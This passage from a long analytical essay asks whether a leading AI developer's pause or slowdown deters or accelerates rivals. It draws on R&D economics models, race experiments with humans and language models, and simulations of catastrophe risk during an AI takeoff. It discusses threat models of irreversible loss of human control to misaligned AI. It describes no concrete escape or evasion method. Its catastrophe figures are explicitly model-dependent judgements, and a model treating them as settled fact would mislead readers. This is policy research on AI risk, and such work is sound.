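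Firms give up because continued silence is evidence that the first stage is impossible. Suppose both firms initially see a 50% chance that it is possible, and each would disclose a success at once. Suppose also that, if it is possible, there is a 75% chance that one of them would have succeeded by a certain point. If neither has disclosed a success by then, the estimated chance that the stage is possible falls to 20%.

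If a leader publicly stops work and says that the technology is too dangerous to build, it also suggests to its rivals that the technology would work. A rival that believes the warning may become more careful, but it also loses some of the doubt that was keeping it out.

Restraint that would keep a rival out at today's costs may only postpone its entry, because costs can fall. In the standard models that Hoppe surveys, the cost of adopting a technology falls over time, so every firm that would gain anything from it eventually adopts. In the example, if the dependent follower's stand-alone cost of 70 fell by 10% a year while first place stayed worth 60, it would become an independent developer after about 18 months. A growing market would shorten that time by raising v1. A leader therefore needs to estimate both c and how fast it is falling.

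### When the leader gains by abstaining

Whether the leader wants to hold back is a separate question. Suppose the technology is worth 100 to the leader if it alone develops it and 80 if a rival follows. Development costs the leader 60. Each programme also causes the leader an expected harm of 15, no matter who runs it.

With no spillovers, the rival whose stand-alone cost is 70 stays out, and the leader develops because it gets 100 − 60 − 15 = 25. If spillovers bring that rival in as a dependent follower, the leader gets 80 − 60 − 30 = −10 from developing. It would get 0 by abstaining, since nobody would build anything, so it prefers to give up a project that it would have carried out without spillovers.

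The choice reverses if the rival is independent, meaning that it goes ahead whatever the leader does. The leader then gets −10 by developing and −15 by abstaining for good, because it still suffers the harm from the rival's programme. Developing is better, though both results are worse than if nobody had built the technology. If the rival enters only when first place is open, developing is better by a much wider margin, 25 against −15.

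The leader's own programme adds to the danger, which weakens the defence that "they will build it anyway". If each programme causes harm h and an independent rival would go ahead regardless, the leader gets 20 − 2h by developing and −h by abstaining, so developing is better only while h is below 20. If h were 25, the leader would get −30 by developing and −25 by abstaining, so it would do better to stay out even though the rival would certainly go ahead.

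A reckless rival doesn't change this comparison either. Suppose the expected harm to the leader from the rival's programme is 40 instead of 15, while the expected harm from its own is still 15. If the rival goes ahead either way, the leader gets −35 by developing and −40 by abstaining. The difference is still 5, because the rival's harm occurs in both cases. A leader that gives a rival's recklessness as its reason for developing has to show that its own work would either make the rival safer or keep the rival out.

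A leader rarely knows which kind of rival it faces. Suppose it thinks that the rival will certainly follow if it develops, but is unsure whether the rival would start alone. With the original harm of 15, developing gives −10 for certain. Abstaining gives 0 if the rival is dependent and −15 if it is independent, so the leader should abstain if it thinks dependence is more than one-third likely. The answer changes if the alternative is a rival that would stay out in any case. Developing then gives either −10 or 25, and the leader should abstain only if the chance of dependence is above five-sevenths, or about 71%. (With several independent developers, one leader's abstention removes only one programme among many, and the decision turns on whose restraint is available.)

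Economists noticed long ago that a leader can hold back because rivals might copy it, though they were thinking of lost profit. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) finds that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but major ones only if imitation is difficult. *Innovation and Imitation in a Duopoly* (Benoit, 1985) shows that a firm may undertake an expensive innovation where it would have passed over a cheap one.

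The entry model can produce the same odd result. If both sides' development costs rise by 10, the dependent follower's stand-alone cost goes from 70 to 80. Following would then cost it 32, so it stays out. The leader's cost rises to 70, but it now has the technology to itself and gets 15, so it develops the technology, which it would have abandoned at the lower cost.

*Forgoing invention to deter entry*, by Creane and Miyagiwa, analyses a case closer to deliberate restraint, in which a monopolist can adopt a better technology for free. Whether or not it does, a potential entrant would use the monopolist's old technology. If the cost of entry is very low or very high, the monopolist adopts the new technology, because its choice cannot affect whether the entrant comes in. At entry costs in between, it may refuse the invention to keep the entrant out. Dependent followers also fall in a middle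 range of costs in the entry model.

In the paper's model, though, production costs depend partly on luck that is specific to each technology. When both firms use the old technology, the entrant has low costs exactly when the monopolist does, so it gains less from a lucky draw. This makes entry less profitable, but not because the monopolist has withdrawn any help. The paper supports the idea that a firm might give up an invention to deter a rival, but it provides no evidence that research spillovers would have this effect.

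### Waiting for someone else to go first

A leader that holds back at first can let the rival develop the technology and then copy it. In the earlier example, the independent rival has a stand-alone cost of 50. If the leader would also save 60% by following, its cost would fall from 60 to 24. If second place is worth 60 to the leader, copying gives it 60 − 24 − 30 = 6, which is better than going first (−10) or abstaining for good (−15).

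The rival can foresee the leader's return. Going first was worth 60 to the rival on the assumption that the leader would stay out for good. If the leader's return would cut that value to 45, the rival would lose 5 by going first, so nobody builds the technology. If the value would fall only to 55, the rival goes first and the leader copies it, which makes two programmes instead of the one there would have been if the leader had stayed out for good.

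When each side would do better by going second (a second-mover advantage), both may hold back in the hope that the other will act. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, describe the textbook version, the war of attrition, in which waiting is costly but the player who outwaits the other wins the prize. They contrast it with preemption, in which an advantage to going first makes both players hurry. It can be hard to tell from the payoffs alone which kind of game is being played, since earlier work they cite finds second-mover advantages in games where players still rush.

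In a simple example from Rasmusen, two firms can each innovate or imitate. A firm that innovates gets 1 whatever the other does. A firm that imitates gets 2 if the other innovates and 0 if it doesn't, so each firm would prefer that the other innovate. In the symmetric equilibrium, each innovates half the time, so a quarter of the time neither does. A leader that could commit itself first would visibly and irreversibly rule out innovating, perhaps by closing its research laboratory, to get its rival to start.

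Going first can also be unattractive to a firm that already leads in research. Reinganum (1985), in *A Two-Stage Model of Research and Development with Endogenous Second-Mover Advantages*, considers firms that first do research and then develop a product. The winner of the research stage may commit its development spending first, and the others respond. In equilibrium, this leader spends less on development than each follower, is the least likely to obtain the patent, and has a lower expected payoff. This disadvantage delays the start of development after research ends. Over both stages, though, the leader expects more revenue than each follower, so leading in research is still rewarded.

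In a model that Hoppe published in 2000 and summarises in her survey, firms wait because they are unsure whether a technology is any good, and once one firm adopts it, the others learn the answer without having to adopt it themselves. If the technology is likely to succeed, each firm tries to adopt before the other. Below a certain probability of success, both prefer to wait. A small drop past that threshold can therefore leave both firms better off, because they stop wasting money on a race to be first. This suggests that waiting is most likely for unproven lines of research, and that a successful demonstration could end it abruptly.

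*Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) contains the published model closest to the entry model. Two identical firms choose when to invest in a new product while demand for it changes unpredictably. The first to invest pays an innovation cost and the second pays an imitation cost, so the ratio of these costs corresponds to 1 − s. Below a critical imitation cost, each firm waits for the other to invest, and above it they race to invest first. If the imitation cost is high enough, the race becomes winner-take-all. Waiting is more attractive in fast-growing and volatile markets, because the option to invest later is worth more.

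By those criteria, we would expect AI developers to wait often. The market is growing fast and is hard to predict, and followers save a lot by copying. Hoppe adds that expensive research favours waiting. Yet the leading developers have mostly hurried. Perhaps they expect first place to be worth far more than second, or expect to earn enough before the copies arrive. If either is true, v2 is small relative to v1, and a leader's restraint is less likely to deter a rival.

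Evidence from other industries is mixed. Hoppe cites work on 50 markets in which almost half the pioneers failed and late movers did better on average, and she sees this as support for her model. But a late mover can succeed because it has more money or a better product, even if it didn't hold back on purpose. She also acknowledges that empirical studies have few explicit links to the theories of learning and rivalry.

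### Telling waiting from restraint for safety

A leader that announces a pause may be waiting to copy a rival, in which case it needs somebody else to go first, or it may be worried about safety, in which case it would prefer that nobody did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* points out that the classic models of research races don't include the risk of a shared disaster, so a firm in them has no safety reason to hold back.

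Advice drawn from those models can therefore be wrong for a dangerous technology. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues regard long waits as a loss to society and want imitation to cost enough to prevent them. They cite two studies of medicines that fit this view, one linking costlier imitation to faster product launches and the other finding that stronger patents speed up the arrival of new drugs. With a dangerous technology, the same protection might encourage a leader to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited.

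A pause is not strong evidence of safety concerns if it costs the leader little. Stańczak and Struski note that established firms often keep selling old products before introducing replacements. An AI developer that delays its next model can likewise keep earning money from its current one for a while. Silence about research is even weaker evidence, because a firm may be hiding its progress to gain an advantage. In Song and Zhao's model, a firm that hides its first-stage solution works on the second stage alone and hopes that its rival will quit.

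The leader's conduct after a rival goes ahead may not show why it stayed out either. A developer that paused for safety could decide that its pause no longer protects anyone and resume, learning from the rival's work just as a copier would. A better test is how it responds beforehand to an offer of a common rule that limits every developer. In the example above, the leader would get 6 by copying the rival but 0 if a common rule kept both out, so a leader that was only waiting to copy would reject the rule.

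## Would a rival already competing do less or more?

When a leader holds back, a rival that is already competing loses some help, which slows it even if its own effort stays the same. The rival may also increase or reduce that effort.

### Lost help and changed effort

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, provide the standard model for separating these effects. Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their combined output. Each starts with a cost of A per unit and can lower it by research. If firm i does an amount x_i and its rival does x_j, firm i's unit cost falls to A − x_i − βx_j. The research spillover, β, is the share of one firm's result that the other also receives. Research costs a firm γx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The firms choose their research first and their output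 afterwards.

The way to solve the model is to work backwards. Once costs are fixed, each firm picks the output that suits it best given the other's, and firm i sells

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The term 2β − 1 determines how the firm reacts to its rival. In this kind of market, a fall in a firm's own cost raises its sales twice as much as an equal fall in its rival's cost lowers them. One unit of the rival's research cuts the firm's cost by β and the rival's cost by 1, so the net effect on the firm's sales is proportional to 2β − 1.

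A firm that sells more also gains more from each reduction in unit cost, so it does more research. The firm earns bq_i² from sales, and the research level that maximises this minus the research cost is

x_i = 2(2 − β)[(a − A) + (2β − 1)x_j] / [9bγ − 2(2 − β)²]

When β is above one half, the firm therefore does more research if its rival does more, and less if its rival does less. When β is below one half, it does the opposite.

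This worked example uses invented numbers, with a − A = 30, b = 1 and γ = 2. The follower's research equals 4.76 plus 0.095 times the leader's when the spillover is 0.8, and 9.38 minus 0.188 times the leader's when it is 0.2. The firms start out identical, each with a total cost reduction of 9.47 in both cases. The table shows what happens to the follower if the leader stops research but keeps selling.

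| Follower | β = 0.8 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own research, before and after | 5.26 → 4.76 | 7.89 → 9.38 |
| Help from the leader, before and after | 4.21 → 0 | 1.58 → 0 |
| Total cost reduction, before and after | 9.47 → 4.76 | 9.47 → 9.38 |
| Change due to lost help | −4.21 | −1.58 |
| Change due to its own effort | −0.50 | +1.48 |

At the high spillover, the leader's halt cuts the follower's progress in half, almost entirely because the follower loses the leader's help. The follower also chooses to do less research, but this adds only a little to the slowdown. At the low spillover, the follower raises its own research by 19% and makes up for nearly all the lost help. The halt then barely slows the follower, while the leader's share of sales drops from 50% to 34%.

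With a spillover between about 0.19 and 0.5, the follower does more research after the leader stops but still ends up with a smaller total improvement. Below 0.19, its extra research more than replaces the leader's help. With no spillover, its cost reduction rises from 8.57 to 12. The 0.5 threshold, below which the follower does more research, holds for any values of a, A, b and γ that give a sensible solution, but the 0.19 threshold depends on how expensive research is. If research cost half as much (γ = 1), the lower threshold would be about 0.33.

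### Why dependence does not settle the reaction

The follower can depend heavily on the leader even when the spillover β is small, if the leader does much more research. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extends the model to firms of different size. In a simple version of that case, the spillover is still 0.2, but the leader finds research cheaper and does 20 units of it. The follower does 5.63 units itself and receives 4 from the leader, so the leader supplies 42% of the follower's progress. This is close to the 44% it supplied in the earlier example with a spillover of 0.8.

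When the leader stops, though, the two followers behave very differently. The one facing the larger leader raises its own research from 5.63 to 9.38, so its total improvement falls only from 9.63 to 9.38. It had been doing little research because the leader had taken so many of the customers, and more research becomes profitable once the leader's advantage disappears.

This is a problem for the copying argument in AI, where leaders spend many times more than followers on computing power. A small leak from a very large research programme can account for much of a follower's progress, and yet the follower may still respond to the leader's halt by spending more, if it has the money and the chips. In the model, a firm can buy any amount of research at a rising price, but a Chinese developer short of chips might want to do 67% more research and be unable to.

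The follower's research also depends on whether the leader keeps selling its existing products, as it does in the examples so far. If the leader left the market, the follower would have every customer and would do 10 units of research, whatever the spillover had been. Even a follower that had relied on a spillover of 0.8 would then improve slightly more than before, by 10 instead of 9.47. If the leader stops developing new systems but keeps selling its old ones, the follower loses the spillover while the leader still takes some of the customers.

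The model also assumes that the follower adds the leader's results to its own. If the two multiply each other's effects, as they can in AI, a halt by the leader makes the follower's own work less productive, which gives it a further reason to cut back. If the leader's results mainly save the follower from running the same experiments, those experiments become worth running once the leader stops. Estimates of the total help a follower receives can't be used to distinguish between these cases. It would be more useful to know what the follower's researchers would do next if they got no new results from the leader.

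The model also leaves out time. To "stop" means to do no research in this round, and the leader has no earlier lead that the follower must first close. The results are best read as a guide to whether a rival would respond with more or less research over one generation of a technology.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin were mainly interested in whether firms should be allowed to cooperate on research while competing for customers. As they restated their result in a 1990 correction, cooperating firms spend more on research than firms that decide separately if spillovers are large, and less if spillovers are small. In the example, cooperation raises each firm's research from 5.26 to 9.38 at a spillover of 0.8 and lowers it from 7.89 to 4.76 at 0.2. A firm deciding alone ignores both the benefit its research brings to the other and the customers it takes away, and large spillovers make the benefit the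 bigger of the two. The finding is usually an argument in favour of joint research. If the technology is dangerous, it is a warning that an agreement to pool research, without a limit on speed, could accelerate the race most where knowledge spreads most easily.

### A race for a prize

In that model, a firm with slightly higher costs keeps somewhat fewer customers. AI developers may instead expect most of the value to go to whichever leads at the end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a second paper by Gan, analyses this kind of race among N identical labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, every lab keeps the value of its business, called its stake, and one lab also wins a prize. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

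Suppose one lab slows down a little. Its rivals slow down in response only if

prize ÷ stake > N(N − 2)

If the ratio is below that figure, they speed up.

The condition comes from two effects that pull against each other. When one lab holds back, each rival's chance of winning, p, rises above 1/N. A head start changes the odds most when a lab's chance is close to one half, so with three or more labs the rivals now get more out of each month they save. That encourages them to hurry. But they also expect to be richer, and a catastrophe would take all of it, so they have more reason to be careful. The gain from a little extra speed, measured against everything the lab stands to lose, is proportional to

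(prize × p(1 − p)) / (stake + prize × p)

Suppose there are three labs, the stake is 1, and one lab withdraws so completely that each rival's chance of winning rises from one third to one half. If the prize is 10, the expression falls from 0.51 to 0.42, so the rivals have less reason to hurry. If the prize is 0.5, it rises from 0.095 to 0.100, so they have slightly more.

Whether rivals speed up or slow down can also depend on the amount of restraint. With a prize of 2, the expression rises from 0.267 to 0.268 if the rivals' chances go up to 36%, but falls to 0.25 if they go up to 50%. A partial slowdown could therefore make rivals hurry a little where a complete stop would slow them down. These figures hold everything else constant and leave out how the two rivals then react to each other. Gan's baseline, with three labs and a prize of three times the stake, is exactly on the boundary. Rivals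 there do not respond to a very small restraint, but they do slow down in response to a large one.

With two labs, N(N − 2) is zero, so any prize is enough to make the rival slow down. The rival's chance of winning was already one half, so a better position gives it more to lose and also makes extra speed less effective. The required ratio is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five, which means the prize must make up more than half, two thirds and three quarters of the industry's total value. The more labs there are, the more likely it is that one lab's small restraint will prompt the others to speed up.

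A bigger prize makes rivals more likely to match a leader's restraint, although other models, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that it makes pausing harder. These findings can both hold because a bigger prize has two effects. It makes every lab race faster from the start, but it also gives a rival whose odds have just improved more to lose from a catastrophe. The second effect depends on the rival taking the danger seriously. A lab that believed its own work could not cause a catastrophe would not have this reason to slow down.

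Gan's model of the race has no spillovers. Each lab works only from its own findings, so a leader that slows down doesn't slow its rivals. The only alternative the paper covers is the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes everything immediately. Most real races lie in between. With partial spillovers, a leader's restraint would delay its rivals too, so their chances of winning would improve by less than the condition assumes. That should weaken their response, whether they do less or more, but nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

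### Taking more risk instead of spending more

A rival without the money or chips to do more research can still go faster by being less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines when it would. Two states compete to be the first to use a technology that brings a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and the same fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can deploy the technology now or wait until it understands it better. At level 3 there is no danger. At lower levels, deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries a larger risk of disaster than deploying a version it has already mastered. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between the states and is less than 1.

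In a simplified case, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its immature version, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing and losing anyway. Let e be how bad losing is for the laggard, on a scale where winning is 0 and a disaster is 1. The expected harm to it is e if it waits and 0.2 + 0.5e if it deploys, so it does better by deploying if e is above 0.4.

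In the full model, the laggard might also catch up, which gives it a reason to wait. Stafford and colleagues find that it takes the risk when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to offer a real chance of winning. A disaster is then more likely while one side is behind than when they are level, because a laggard that has caught up can get the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it waits, and the danger increases if it draws level. The formal result requires particular ranges of risk and of progress, but the paper's calculations suggest that it holds more widely. The leader may also become more reckless when it faces a laggard willing to take the risk, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

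These results have mixed implications for a leader considering withholding help. Keeping a weak rival weak may be the safest course. But keeping a hostile and fairly capable rival just behind could prolong the period when it is most tempted to gamble, and a pause that let it catch up might even reduce the danger. This is an inference from the model, not one of its results. In the model, each side's knowledge advances by chance at the same fixed rate whatever the other does, so there are no spillovers and neither side chooses its research effort. The model describes how a rival behaves in a given position, but not how the leader's restraint would change that position.

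According to the paper, safety research can also backfire. In one example, where enmity is 0.3, the laggard gambles if deploying its most powerful version has less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and it can hold back if the risk is higher. Lowering the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore make each attempt slightly safer but lead to attempts that would not otherwise have happened. Large enough improvements reduce the overall danger, and smaller ones are enough when enmity is high, because the laggard would have gambled anyway.

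### Simulated races

All these models assume that rivals calculate what to do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people choose. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as competing technology companies. In each round, the two companies chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved a company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a larger immediate payoff. Each company received 2 if both chose unsafe development and 1 if both chose safe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe company received 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

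The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100, or the two players split it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

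The preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The results relevant to restraint come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 later decisions.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to follow their opponent's last move. This is somewhat encouraging for a leader considering restraint, though the evidence is limited. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. In another regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

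The effect of position is even less robust, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safe development, each additional step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead made, if anything, slightly more unsafe choices.

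The game's rules may also have produced part of the effect. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take the higher immediate payment without risk. A real developer that was behind and cut corners would not have that protection. One player's recklessness also did not endanger the other, so the game left out the fear of a shared disaster, which might persuade a real rival to match a leader's caution.

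*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 sequences of play from seven language models in the same race with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In a statistical model of each group's choices, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive power for people and 51% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices were better predicted by its position in the race.

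The researchers also ran 180 races with three to five companies, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when its instructions described the company's executive as willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. The researchers did not assign positions at random, and unsafe choices help a company move ahead, so this reversal may not be evidence of how leading affects behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development between 84% and 87% of the time in every position unless instructed otherwise.

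Such models may also follow the game poorly. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Results like these are a poor guide to what the managers of an AI company would do, though they would matter more if companies began delegating such decisions to models.

Neither experiment includes spillovers. A player's progress depends only on its own choices, so a leader that plays safe loses half a step per round and its follower loses nothing. Players also could not stop completely or commit to playing safe in later rounds. The experiments therefore give some evidence on whether people imitate caution, but they leave out the lost help on which the copying argument relies. Experimenters could add it with a small rule change that gives the follower an extra fraction of the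 leader's last step. They could vary that fraction between groups and use a script to slow the leader at a random moment. They could then see whether followers begin to ease off as the spillover grows, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model predicts, or speed up whenever they see a chance to take the lead.

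## How long a leader can stop or slow before it is overtaken

If a leader stops and a rival carries on, overtaking the leader usually takes the rival longer than the raw lead, the number of months by which it trails. A follower that has been learning from the leader slows down as it runs out of things to learn. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* works out how much extra time this gives the leader.

### The time a halted leader has

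In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's monthly progress is

a + δG

G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower. The progress the follower would make each month through its own research, with nothing to learn from the leader, is a (unrelated to the a in the earlier price formula). The diffusion rate, δ, is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, so diffusion is faster the further behind the follower is.

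Suppose a is 1, the gap is 30 and δ is 4/30, or about 13% a month. The follower gains 4 a month from diffusion and 1 from its own research, so it moves at 5 a month. If the leader also moves at 5 a month, the gap stays at 30 and the raw lead is 6 months.

If the leader now halts, after three months the gap is down to 17.6 and the follower's speed has fallen to 3.4. After six months, when the follower should have caught up judging by the raw lead, the gap is still 9.4 and the follower's speed is 2.2. It catches up after about 12 months, when its speed is only 1.

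The catch-up time, which is how many months a halted leader would stay ahead, has a simple formula. The gap shrinks each month by a + δG, which is δ times the quantity G + a/δ. That quantity therefore shrinks at a constant percentage rate. It equals a/δ when the gap reaches zero, so it has to shrink by a factor of 1 + δG/a. This takes

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, that is ln(5) divided by 0.133, or 12.1 months.

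For a given raw lead, the time a follower needs to catch up depends only on how much of its speed comes from diffusion when the leader halts.

| Share of the follower's speed from diffusion | Catch-up time with a 6-month raw lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

The latecomer described earlier, which learns nothing from the leader, belongs in the first row. The pure copyist would keep getting closer but never catch up, so a leader can't tell from a measured lag alone how long it could stop without being overtaken.

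### Slowing instead of stopping

A leader that only slows down keeps adding to the gap while the follower closes it. If the leader moves at speed ν, the gap changes each month by ν − a − δG. It stops changing at a resting gap of

(ν − a) / δ

The resting gap is positive, and the follower never overtakes, if the leader moves faster than the follower's own research. At lower speeds the gap is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader. This table shows what happens in the example when the leader slows from a speed of 5.

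| Leader's new speed | Gap after 12 months | Follower's speed after 12 months | Follower overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 2.6 | Never |
| 1 | 6.1 | 1.8 | Never |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | After 16.5 months |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | After 12.1 months |

If the leader cuts its speed by 60%, to 2, the gap settles towards 7.5 and the follower eventually slows by the same amount, with no agreement between them. However slowly the leader goes, though, the follower's own research will keep it moving at a speed of at least 1.

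The share of a follower's speed that comes from diffusion therefore limits how much a leader can slow the whole race without giving up first place. If that share is 80%, the leader could slow the race to one fifth of its present speed, but if it is 50%, only to half.

Slowing also uses up part of the lead, which the leader might want later. In the example, a leader that has moved at a speed of 2 for a year could then halt for only about 7 months before the follower caught up, compared with 12 at the start. After two years at a speed of 1, it could halt for only about a month. If the most dangerous stage is still to come, a leader may do better to save its lead for then.

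### Where the 81% comes from

Gan calculated the figure quoted earlier, that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, by assuming the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time and finding the values of a and δ that fit. The resulting diffusion rate is 10.6% of the gap per month. The 81% is slightly higher than the 80% in the simple example because the full model lets own research speed up over time.

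The 81% is thus inferred from two assumptions about time, rather than measured from what anyone has copied. Both assumptions come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months and estimates, without showing a calculation, that China would need approximately a year to catch up if the US halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the lead because it attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Citing the 81% as evidence that China depends on American work is therefore circular, since the one-year estimate already assumes that dependence.

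The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its essay *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Its members say that the August proposals are tentative and that they spent less than a week on them. Such proposals are a reasonable way to start a discussion but a weak basis for a figure as precise as 81%.

Even if the 12-month figure is right, the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion depends heavily on the raw lead. In the simple version of the model, that share is 94% if the raw lead is 4 months and 58% if it is 8 months. Published measurements of the Chinese lag cover the whole range from 4 to 8 months.

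Researchers could estimate a and δ more directly by comparing the follower's speed at different gaps. If a follower moved at 5 when the gap was 30 and at 3 when the gap was 15, each point of gap would add 0.133 to its speed, and its speed at zero gap would be 1. This would require a capability scale on which equal steps represent equal progress, and a follower whose own research stayed constant between the two measurements. Both conditions are hard to meet, but even a rough estimate would be better evidence than a guess about the catch-up time.

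*Agreements Have a Clock* is also an unrefereed working paper, and AI software produced its algebra and code under Gan's direction. A reader can check the catch-up formula by hand, but the simulated probabilities of catastrophe are much harder to check and deserve less confidence until other researchers reproduce them.

### What a pause does to the danger

The simulation covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do all the work of software engineers and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the leading country completes this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance that its own programme causes a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Each month that a capable system exists adds to the danger, and so does each step to a more capable one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger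 for all later systems.

If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe from either one is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for the first 12 months, the chance falls to 29%, compared with 27% if both pause for 12 months, so a lone pause reduces the risk almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length. But a mutual pause can last longer. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance to 7%, while a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months.

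These figures, which seem to contradict the overtaking argument, depend on what the leader does while it waits. In the 29% case, it moves all its research compute into safety, which makes its safety knowledge grow slightly more than twice as fast as usual. If it instead uses the compute to serve customers and does no safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 80% to 71%. Most of the benefit of waiting therefore comes from the safety research done in that time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

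The figures also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If the follower's programme instead remains dangerous until it too has finished, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and 94% after the leader's 12-month pause. With the 24-month mutual pause, it is 79% instead of 7%. One reason these chances are so high is that Gan assumes the follower builds safety knowledge at only half the leader's normal rate. If it matched that rate, the leader's pause would reduce the chance to 62%. These figures are more relevant than the 29% to a government that does not expect its own AI to neutralise a rival's.

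The starting figure of 75% is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which offers it as an example. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares it with other estimates. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also gives 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. The Samotsvety and survey figures don't assume a fast takeoff, so they should be lower, but the difference is large. If the leader's own risk at full speed were 25%, a race between the two countries would carry a 28% risk, and there would be much less risk for a pause to remove.

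A slower takeoff hardly changes how long the leader can pause, but it does change how much the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the takeoff takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the leader can pause for at most 11.9 months without being overtaken. Starting that pause about 15 months into the takeoff works best, and leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 87% in a race.

### Why some limits make things worse

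The AI Futures Project proposes several ways for the US government to slow its developers. Gan simulates versions of these proposals in which the follower continues at its own pace. The first three columns of figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger. Those figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader | From the follower | If the follower's danger continues |
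|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The last two policies make the leader's own programme safer. With no follower, they would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively. With a follower, they increase the total chance of catastrophe because they allow fast progress early on, when systems are fairly safe, and slow the leader near the end. The follower then catches up, so the world has two extremely capable programmes instead of one, and the follower knows much less about safety.

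This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which prefers a cap on risk if governments can run it well. The group argues that slowing down late is best, since the danger is greatest then and more capable AI can help with safety research. But it also notes that if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models, it may be better to slow down earlier, while models are less capable. That exception applies in the race Gan simulates. Gan and the group disagree mainly about how much the follower learns from the leader, and a country that could stop most of the diffusion would have a better case for slowing down late.

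Going more slowly throughout can also backfire. When the leader cuts the share of its compute used for research from 5% to 0.85%, its contribution to the danger falls from 11% to 4%, but the follower's rises from 31% to 64%. The leader takes 47 months to finish, and the follower is close behind for much of that time, with weaker safety knowledge.

The policies rank differently in the last column, where the follower stays dangerous until it finishes. The very slow policy is best, at 67%, and the 12-month pause, at 94%, is only slightly better than full speed. A slow leader helps partly by giving the follower more time to build up its own safety knowledge. Whether a leader should pause and then hurry, or go slowly throughout, therefore depends on whether finishing first would make the other programme safe.

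### If diffusion does not fade in proportion

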